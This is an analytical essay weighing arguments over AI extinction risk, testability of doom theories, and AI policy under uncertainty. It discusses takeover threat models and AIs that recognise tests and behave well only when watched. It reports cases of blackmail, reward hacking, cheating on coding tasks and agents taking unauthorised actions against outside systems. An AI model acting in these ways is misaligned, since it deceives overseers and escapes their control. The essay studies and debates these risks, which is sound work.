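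But people are still alive in the first version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call an unrealistic toy example. Together, the stories make a better case that people would lose control than that they would all die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise presents loss of control as the book's one easy prediction. To predict extinction, we need a further reason, and by Alexander's account the disaster story offers two. The AI might kill people directly once it no longer needed them, or its factories might expand until people died as a side effect, for instance because waste heat had boiled the oceans.

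The thesis keeps to the limits on form that Yudkowsky set himself in 2008, because it includes no date, rate or route. He also required lopsided support, and the two cases differ in how well they meet that requirement. It is hard to think of any reason why engineers who think a million times faster would make slower progress on chips, but easier to think of reasons why a superintelligence might leave some people alive, or why its developers might find a way to control it.

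Alexander says MIRI's staff are reluctant to state their own probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but he guesses it is about 95–99%. One defender of the book has replied to complaints about overconfidence that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the claim itself, not for a particular degree of confidence in it. That describes the book fairly, but a claim that everyone will die allows no exceptions, so a reader can reasonably ask what rules them out.

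### Whether gradual progress would change the end

Alexander accepts much of the reasoning. He agrees that nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals, and he finds it hard to put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5–10%. But his probability of doom is under 25%, and he dislikes the disaster story, in which a new technique lets an AI called Sable become much smarter by running on more chips at once. Alexander thinks this technique conveniently produces the sudden jump that the authors expect and more moderate people doubt. He writes that if the authors consider such a jump likely, they should have spent more time defending it.

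Clara Collier made a similar complaint in *More Was Possible*, writing that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. In a comment under a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she agreed that she had at first overstated the authors' view of sudden progress. She still maintained that their scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems.

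In comments under Bensinger's reply, the philosopher William MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". He expects progress to accelerate greatly. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, and he gives a 10–20% probability to a much larger acceleration. He could not see how anyone could be so confident that the safety work people can do now, with help from AI systems at about human level and any extra time they can gain, will be insufficient.

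These critics doubt that every path leads to the same end state. If AI improves gradually, developers may see small failures and learn how to prevent larger ones. Some paths would then lead to a good outcome, which would make the end state hard to predict.

Bensinger answers that the sudden jump is not essential. He says that the story bases Sable's leap on how OpenAI's o3 model performed on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and that AI progress in the story stalls at around human level. He then imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers for a coup, and earlier tests of his loyalty may not show what he will do then. An AI would also have changed by that point. Bensinger thinks slower progress is better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot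 one.

As the general's case shows, nobody can safely test an AI in a situation where it could actually take over. Earlier tests may therefore mislead us, but it doesn't follow that they nearly always will. Many generals have had enough troops for a coup and never attempted one. To conclude that the AI would try to take over, we have to rely on the earlier claim that training leaves it with drives that people did not choose and cannot repair. Bensinger supports that claim with examples from current systems, such as safeguards that fail when a user switches to Portuguese. These examples are evidence that present methods are fragile, but they are weaker evidence about what developers could achieve with better methods and several more years.

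Bensinger also argued that a 10% chance of ruin would be reason enough to stop. Many of the book's critics might accept this, but it isn't evidence that the probability is 95% rather than 10%.

### Concepts with no history of use

In 2008, Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was relying on untested concepts of his own and so had to show why anyone should accept them. Yudkowsky replied that this gave him too much credit, since the mathematician I. J. Good had already suggested that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would set off an "intelligence explosion", and many AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson answered that earlier accounts were vague by the standards of research on economic growth. His original point still holds, because many people can believe an idea that no one has tested.

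Later in the debate, Hanson argued that theories are very easy to invent, and that we should test concepts on familiar cases before we apply them to remote ones. Yudkowsky thought the familiar cases left out what mattered most. He asked what would have happened to Moore's law if, from 1970, researchers as able as humans had run on computers and become faster with each new generation of chips. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had built from standard parts. Yudkowsky objected that its machine workers become cheaper over time but never think faster.

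Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky considered this a serious mistake because having a hundred times as many people does not produce the same results as giving the original group a hundred times as many years. He also asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson would stop calling it tested. Hanson said there was no sharp line, and that people should be less confident the further they move from cases where others have tried the concepts they are using.

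That answer allows us to use the weak inside view but limits what we can conclude from it. Yudkowsky can reply that we have nothing better in a new situation, and he may be right. If so, we should use untested concepts when we have to, but we still shouldn't be nearly certain of what they imply.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed making the dispute more exact by having each side write down, as a curve, how much further improvement an AI would get from a given investment in improving itself. Each side could then use evidence such as human evolution and the progress of chess programs to say which curves it thinks history has ruled out.

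Whether an AI's self-improvement levels off or accelerates depends on how large each improvement is relative to the last. Suppose an AI improves by one point, and each improvement allows another that is 0.9 times as large. The total gain levels off at ten points. If each improvement is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the size of the first, and later ones are larger still. Someone who only pictures an AI improving itself could have either case in mind.

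## The demand for a tested theory

Hanson wanted concepts that other people had already tried on other problems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a narrower demand of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about how training shapes what an AI wants. They want to know what the theory predicts about the AI systems people already use.

They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory of training "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for superintelligence and none for earlier systems. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that people could make. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable in that strict sense, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. The complaint is that nobody can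 run this test early enough to use the result.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens with the charge that their work will destroy the world. Their obvious interest in rejecting that charge is a good reason to check their claims about the evidence, but it doesn't affect whether a theory should make predictions.

### What the theory should have predicted

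Barnett had made the argument earlier, in a comment on an announcement by MIRI. He understood several people there to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. His own estimate was below 20%. He argued that a model of the world that supports such a sweeping claim should also produce novel predictions about the years before doom, so that other people could check the model. He knew of no major prediction of this kind from MIRI that had come true in twenty years.

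Another participant argued that someone who can predict a long-run outcome should also be able to use the same theory to make at least a few predictions about what happens before it. For example, someone who can forecast the climate of 2100 can also tell us something about the climate of 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where in the sky it will appear before it hits.

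One reply gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. As with the melting ice cube, though, physicists trust the theory because it has passed tests on other cases, and Barnett was asking for a similarly tested theory.

Barnett and colleagues derive a prediction on their opponents' behalf. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they often give it new tools. If training had left these systems with goals hostile to ours, we should expect to catch some of them plotting, and we rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings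 homemade cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but we don't take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book. It lists cases such as an AI that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say the list fits a theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues consider every item on it rare and recognisably human. S.K., the critic who annotated the essay, disputes that the behaviour is recognisably human, pointing out that one version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be very reassuring, given the harm whole nations have done.

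This exchange is in tension with the essay's title. No evidence can count against a theory that is compatible with everything, yet Barnett and colleagues say that the listed cases point the opposite way and that the plots the theory would "most naturally predict" have not turned up. Both complaints can be right only if the theory has two versions, an earlier one whose prediction failed and a later one that makes none. They allege roughly this, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along. If so, the fault lies in how two people have defended the theory, and someone else could still state it in a form that makes testable predictions.

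Another commenter raised a similar difficulty for MIRI's supporters. If their observations over the years made them more confident, those observations must have been more likely on their theory than on its rivals. The opposite observations should then have made them less confident, so the theory was testable all along. One answer was that people also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem. Another participant said that he had become more confident mostly because other people's reasons for optimism were poor, and he predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of how to align AI. That prediction can be checked, but it concerns researchers rather than AI systems, and it would also hold if the problem were merely unsolved.

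### Whether a theory is testable only against a rival

Kokotajlo replies to Barnett that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. When people call a theory unfalsifiable, he says, they can only mean that it makes the same predictions as some rival. The rival is then equally unfalsifiable, so the complaint gives no reason to prefer either theory. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone should instead say that she finds it unlikely on other grounds and doesn't expect to see anything soon that would change her mind.

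He illustrated this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone predicts that the fire will kill the dog. If a neighbour says the fire will go out, they can test their disagreement early by seeing whether the room gets hotter and brighter. But if the neighbour agrees about the heat and still thinks the dog will somehow be fine, they have nothing to test until the end. Kokotajlo thinks the AI debate went this way. MIRI said that advanced AI was coming and would kill everyone, and most people denied both claims. As evidence accumulated that advanced AI was coming, they accepted that claim and began calling the other unfalsifiable.

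An opponent objected that falsifiability, in the ordinary sense of the word, isn't symmetric. If Jesus returns tomorrow, the claim that he won't return is falsified, but if he doesn't, the claim that he will return still isn't. Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day is a little evidence against the claim that he will return. That is true, but the evidence is very weak. Someone who gave the return a 10% chance over the next century would have to lower that figure by less than three millionths after a day without it.

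Kokotajlo's principle holds in the case that matters most in this dispute, where two theories give the same probability to everything we will see before some date. Nothing we see before then can favour either theory, even if one sounds more scientific. Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* gives the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. The next toss could refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to assume that coins from the street always land heads.

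The same coin also shows why Barnett wanted risky predictions. If it lands heads ten times in a row, the always-heads theory gains on the fair-coin theory by a factor of 1,024, because any of those tosses could have refuted it. A theory that allows any result can't be refuted outright, but it can't gain much support either. The lack of risky predictions is therefore no evidence that MIRI's theory is false. It does mean that the theory lacks the support it would have gained by passing such tests, so its supporters need other grounds for their confidence.

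Kokotajlo's test is also easy to satisfy if the rival theory is weak. The prediction of doom can be tested against the view that advanced AI is impossible, and has been doing well against it. Philosophers have discussed this problem. Elliott Sober proposed a contrastive criterion of testability as an improvement on falsifiability, but Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objected that it limits background assumptions so weakly that almost any theory passes. The relevant rival to the prediction of doom is Barnett and colleagues' view that AI will become very powerful and have faults, but that people will correct them.

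Kokotajlo would reserve talk of falsifiability for judging people. Fortune-tellers carefully avoid saying anything their listeners would dispute, while good forecasters look for disagreements with others and offer to bet on them. He thinks MIRI does better at this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett seems to apply a similar standard. He told Kokotajlo that he would not call his views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

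### Dangers that appear late

Some defenders accept that the theory makes no predictions about present systems and argue that it shouldn't. One of these defenders, commenting on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, argued that there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from very capable systems. If a person can think of a way to deceive the people training an AI, a future AI presumably could too, even if no current model can. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

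This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the absence of plots as proof of safety. But it would work for almost any invented danger, since we can always place the threshold just above what exists, so we need an independent reason to put it there. In this case there is one, because whether an AI can deceive testers or survive without human help clearly depends on how capable it is. This only explains why a hostile AI would wait, however, and we still need a reason to think that the AI is hostile.

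Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a single threshold. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down yet can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar long middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They expect people to find and fix problems during that stage, as happened with cars and planes. They say this approach has already worked with language models, which became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed faults and patched them, without first having to find a general solution.

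Their plan depends on the faults being visible. S.K. thinks the most advanced models can probably detect when someone is testing them, and a model that can do this might behave well only during the test. Critics of psychoanalysis have long complained about similar arguments, in which a patient denies that she is repressing something and the analyst takes her denial as a sign of repression.

Roush (2005), in *Testability and Candor*, examined such cases and said that a theory "lacks candor" in a given test if its truth would affect how reliable the test is. She concluded that suspicion is the right first response, but that such a theory can still be good science. Copernicus's theory had the same problem. If people cannot feel the Earth move, the sky looks much the same to the naked eye whether the Earth turns or the heavens do. Astronomers then had good reason to trust only naked-eye observation.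 Such a theory can be tested by finding separate evidence about the test itself, or by using another test whose reliability wouldn't depend on whether the theory is true. Roush notes that psychoanalysis turned out to be testable by means other than the patient's own word.

The idea that a model behaves well because someone is testing it is a legitimate hypothesis, but its supporters need evidence, independent of the good behaviour itself, that models can tell tests from real use and act differently when they can.

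Until the people who make a claim have a tested theory to support it, the claim may be true and still not deserve much confidence. In another discussion of the same question, two participants agreed that a practically untestable claim should arouse suspicion when someone makes it with high confidence. This objection applies to MIRI's reported estimate of 95% or more, but not to MacAskill's 1–40%. It also applies to confident optimists, because if a claim can't be tested, neither can its denial. For example, one participant in the discussion under Barnett and colleagues put the chance that any one person or AI would come to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, and said that this bound was just a guess.

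### When good behaviour is evidence

Yudkowsky compares friendly AI to an investment fund that has paid back 144% to everyone who withdrew after two years. An honest and very skilful manager would have made these payments, but so would a swindler who funded them with new investors' money to attract more investment. The payments are about equally likely under either theory, so they barely help us choose between them.

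The example of cookies at the office has the same structure, because a generous coworker and a poisoner would both bring cookies. We eat them because we know from long experience that poisoners are very rare; the cookies themselves are almost no evidence either way. We distrust the fund because we know that hardly anyone honestly earns 20% a year without fail. Both judgments rest almost entirely on background knowledge, and nobody has comparable experience with the motives of AI systems. Barnett and colleagues treat AI like the coworker and Yudkowsky treats it like the fund, but neither example can show which comparison is right.

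We can use likelihood ratios to say more exactly when good behaviour would help. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation on one theory divided by its probability on another, and multiplying our earlier odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose an AI with the motives its developers intended passes every safety test. An AI with harmful hidden motives also passes if it can recognise the tests; otherwise, it has a 50% chance of failing each one. We start with even odds on which kind of AI we have, and it passes ten tests in a row.

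| Chance that a harmful AI could recognise the tests | Chance that it passes all ten | Odds that the AI is as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 50.05% | 2 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91 to 1 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,024 to 1 |

The second row illustrates Roush's point with numbers. More tests of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about the tests themselves. After a thousand passes, the odds would still be 2 to 1. Evidence that cut the chance of recognition from 50% to 1% would shift the odds far more than the next 990 passes.

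The numbers are invented, and real systems of either kind would fail some tests through incompetence. The example also leaves out an AI whose motives change as it becomes more capable, which no test of the present version could rule out. Still, the example suggests how to weigh the millions of ordinary conversations that Barnett and colleagues cite. They are strong evidence against a hostile, careless AI, which would have given itself away by now, but weak evidence against a hostile AI that is patient and knows it can't yet win. The patient AI requires more assumptions, however, so anyone who proposes it should assign it a lower initial probability.

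### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, more than one AI company disclosed that its agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Such behaviour is much more likely under some theories than others, which is not true of a polite conversation.

This evidence counts most heavily against the view that present training reliably keeps AI systems within the limits their developers set. Barnett and colleagues never held that view. They named reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, as one of the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did it. An agent that oversteps its permissions to get a better result would be a more serious case of reward hacking.

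Yudkowsky and Soares can claim that they expected trouble too, but others shared that general expectation. A commenter under the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced it back to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A Lego robot described in 2004 earned its reward for staying on a track by going back and forth along one straight stretch. Philosophers still disagree about whether a theory should get extra credit for predicting a result in advance, which Deborah Mayo calls "a very old battle" in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020). That dispute hardly matters here, because both sides could have made the prediction.

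Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of such incidents by 2026 was 60% under the book's theory, 40% under the Mechanize view, and 5% under the view that training reliably works. The incidents would then favour the book's theory over the view that training reliably works by twelve to one, but over the Mechanize view by only three to two.

Someone who holds the Mechanize view can read the incidents as a more dangerous form of a known fault, which the companies noticed and can now work on. Someone persuaded by the book can say that training left the agents with drives nobody chose, and that more capable agents found new ways to act on them. Both readings are plausible, but the incidents weaken an argument on each side. The progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is less convincing as a sign that control keeps improving when later systems have done things that earlier ones could not, although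 a rise in incidents could also just reflect more agents with more access. The defence that dangerous AI would stay quiet until it could win also looks weaker now that agents far from that point have acted against outsiders. If warning signs can appear before that point, it is reasonable to ask the theory's supporters what the next ones will be.

Both theories make testable predictions. If correction works as Barnett and colleagues expect, incidents should become rarer relative to the amount of work agents do, even as the agents become more capable. If developers are only suppressing symptoms, as Bensinger argues, each fix should work in the situations it was made for, but new kinds of misconduct should appear in others. Outsiders could check this within a few years if companies published their incidents and the amount of work their agents had done. A steady rise in new kinds of misconduct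 would be evidence against the Mechanize view. A fall would be harder to interpret, because it would also occur if agents had learned to recognise when someone was watching.

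## The objection to using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy

A government that has to decide on AI rules now cannot wait years to see which theory of training does better. It could instead ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is and weigh that risk against the sacrifices needed to prevent it. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a 10% chance of happening, this method treats it as a certain loss of 100, so removing the risk would be worth any sacrifice smaller than that. When the possible loss is billions of lives, even a 1% chance can seem to justify drastic steps, such as stopping AI development.

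In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no existing estimate is good enough to base policy on. They object to a state restricting people based on these estimates. They don't mind researchers or companies forecasting AI risk, and they largely agree that a unique event can have a probability.

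### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic of her probability estimate. She can point to past cases, derive the estimate from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment because her earlier forecasts were accurate.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they use, which is good enough for setting a premium. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is ever uniquely correct, so AI differs from car insurance only in degree, but they think the difference is huge. In their view, extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That goes a little too far, since such cases can supply a starting estimate, though a very weak one,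 as Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 shows.

A reliable model can supply a probability when there are no past cases to count. A poker player who has seen five cards, four of them hearts, knows that nine of the other 47 are hearts, so she has a 19% chance of drawing one next. Asteroid forecasts combine a model with observation. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide.

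To apply this method to AI, we would need to know how much rarer incidents become as they get more severe. The break-ins of 2026 are small events of roughly the right kind, but nobody knows that relationship, or whether a takeover would follow it. The risk also depends on future inventions and government decisions, which are much harder to model than an asteroid's path. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power advanced AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid model, and even if it were right, it would not show whether people would keep control.

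The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. But if someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have shown they can predict. Forecasters also disagree. In one 2022 tournament, the more worried AI experts gave probabilities of extinction at least 100 times higher than the less worried superforecasters did.

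Because long-run forecasts take so long to score, some researchers instead reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This worked as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they work harder, and on their having no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that hard work helps much when there is so little evidence to find, and add that forecasters can now start from the published results of earlier tournaments.

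Even if all three ways of justifying the probabilities fail, it doesn't follow that a government should ignore them, since governments often act on uncertain judgments. The objection also needs the political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that bans the release of open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download and run) owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited from them. Telling them that forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 10% is not an explanation unless the forecasters can explain that figure.

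The premise is attractive, but it also applies to decisions not to restrict AI. People who don't build AI will share in any catastrophe, so they could equally demand a reason for being exposed to that risk. Reasonable people also reject the belief that the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a defensible political view, but evidence about the quality of forecasts can't establish it.

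### Whether a track record could expose exaggerated fears

Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

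A footnote gives their reasoning. G's lowest forecast, ε, is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which are a fraction ε of all events. F's average advantage is therefore tiny, roughly proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Luck makes each forecaster's average score vary by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts. For F's advantage to exceed this variation, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which gives their two figures.

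This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. A more exact version makes the objection look even stronger. F's average advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule, which raises the numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

But if F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. They give identical forecasts on 99% of the questions, so their scores there are identical whatever happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between their scores on a single question then has a standard deviation of only about ε/2, or 0.005, and an average of 0.000025. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, which requires

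N ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000.

The same calculation for the Brier rule gives about 81,000.

| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor | Different questions, more exactly | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

The last column is approximate because only a handful of the rare events would happen in a sample of that size, but about 100,000 questions is the right order of magnitude under either rule. Only the roughly 1% of questions on which F and G disagree matter to the comparison, so a tournament made up entirely of such questions would need about a thousand.

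Larger exaggerations of probability take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's figures imply a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰), while the second's make it almost certain, so the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1.

So we can detect the exaggeration in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that an overall score is a poor way to do it. Under the Brier rule, F would lose his whole advantage if he were off by 0.06 percentage points on every question. No real forecaster is that accurate, so someone who judges ordinary events slightly better will usually outscore someone who judges rare events much better. To find out who exaggerates rare risks, we would have to score hundreds of rare-event questions separately,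 then assume that skill on those questions carries over to AI catastrophe. Having to make that assumption is the main weakness of relying on a track record here, and scoring more forecasts about other things would not remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes a very low forecast if the event happens, so they think a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities will report the higher end. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Her best report under either rule is the average, 0.37%, which is well above the middle value of 0.1%. They suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But for a decision about a single event, 0.37% is the probability that follows from her beliefs, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

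Their other explanation is that people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. This is plausible, but we don't know how large the effect is. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think only advocates of restrictions have to justify their numbers. That may be fair in a political argument, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

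### What the numbers are still good for

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the word "negligible", and that different people understand such words very differently.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling her views optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using such probabilities in policy, take this as a sign that people read very different things into the same number. But they also say 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism at about 0.015%. By giving a number, Khan exposed a disagreement that nobody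 would have noticed if she had only called herself an optimist.

Numbers also let us check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The example supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "a bit more worrying".

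She also thinks we can learn from how a forecast changes. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news reports conflicted, while the Metaculus estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Forecasters did this without a close reference class, but they had new evidence every week and an answer within months. A forecast of AI catastrophe might change for years without anyone learning whether it was accurate.

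The two sides partly agree on accountability. Hickman wants to keep track of who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of technical milestones and economic effects, if the questions are clear and measure something useful. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would reach parity with humans before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in maths, physics and computer science. They thought such exams were weak evidence about whether AI could replace workers, let alone about existential risk.

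A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also counts against the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a policy would raise or lower it. It can be easier to judge the direction of an effect than its size, and they do give reasons, such as the danger of relying on a few companies. But those reasons are causal arguments that no tested model supports, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept such arguments from the other side as a basis for restrictions. Unreliable forecasts also don't favor a risk estimate of 0.01% over one of 10%.

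Another reader objected that even with excellent forecasts of the overall risk, a policymaker would not know how much a particular law would change it. If the overall risk is 5%, a law might lower it to 4% or raise it to 6%. With asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. With AI, it is unclear what "nobody intervenes" would mean, because companies already work on making their systems controllable to meet customer demand.

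### Deciding without a single number

One alternative is to use a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probability. A person who thinks the evidence supports anything from 0.01% to 10% keeps the whole range and checks whether a policy is worth its cost at both ends. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and each of two measures would halve its probability. The benefit of either measure is 500 times the original probability, so it lies between 0.05 and 50 units. A measure that costs 0.02 units is worth it throughout the range, but one that costs 1 unit is worth it only if the original probability is above 0.2%, and the range includes values on both sides of that figure. In that case, some decision theorists would prepare for the worst figure in the range, while others would allow either choice.

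This approach avoids false precision and identifies cheap measures that people with very different estimates should agree on. But it only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to choose the ends of the range, and a sceptic can ask how that choice is justified.

Robust decision making goes further and looks for policies that do acceptably well in many futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. Analysts describe the futures, test each policy in all of them, find where it fails and try to repair it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five futures for this purpose. In some, AI progress slows, in others it continues, and in one it takes off and badly controlled systems pose severe risks. The office did not estimate how likely each future is, but warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do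 nothing.

A common way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The scores in this example are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Better defences and incident reporting | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
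| Strict licensing of AI | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Better defences score close to the best option in every scenario, so they rank first here. But if they were useless against a take-off, their score there would fall from 4 to 0, their largest regret would rise to 7, and strict licensing would rank first. The method shows which disagreement matters, but someone still has to judge how well defences would work against very advanced AI.

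Choosing which futures to plan for also requires judging how likely they are. Planners leave out an alien invasion, for example, because they think it too unlikely. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal to build up governments' ability to respond to many possible futures, states as its first assumption that there is a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will change the world as much as farming or industry did. This is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and more people could accept it, but it is still a judgment about likelihood.

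The third alternative is to describe the range of outcomes without giving odds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. This range is based on four OECD scenarios. As summarised by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, they run from a stall to systems that match or surpass people at work that can be done remotely. Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, although the report does not necessarily represent their views.

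A range of AI progress from a stall to a dramatic acceleration reflects how little anyone knows, and it gives officials a reason not to plan for only one future. But it excludes almost nothing, so it gives little help to an official with a limited budget. Bengio and colleagues call her problem an "evidence dilemma". If she acts too early, she may lock in measures that don't work, and if she waits for conclusive data, society may be unprepared for serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so they don't tell her which mistake to risk.

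### Resilience as a policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and expect its effects to be large but to take decades, with people remaining in control. They recognise that others expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, and doubt that evidence will soon settle the matter. They argue that a compromise policy won't work, because a measure that reduces the risks in one view can increase those in the other. For instance, concentrating AI in a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those companies more power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws.

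They therefore want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide it into four groups of measures:

- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building up expertise, research and transparency, so that governments can respond well
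- adding defences that are useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI capabilities more widely, for example through open-weight models and competition between companies.

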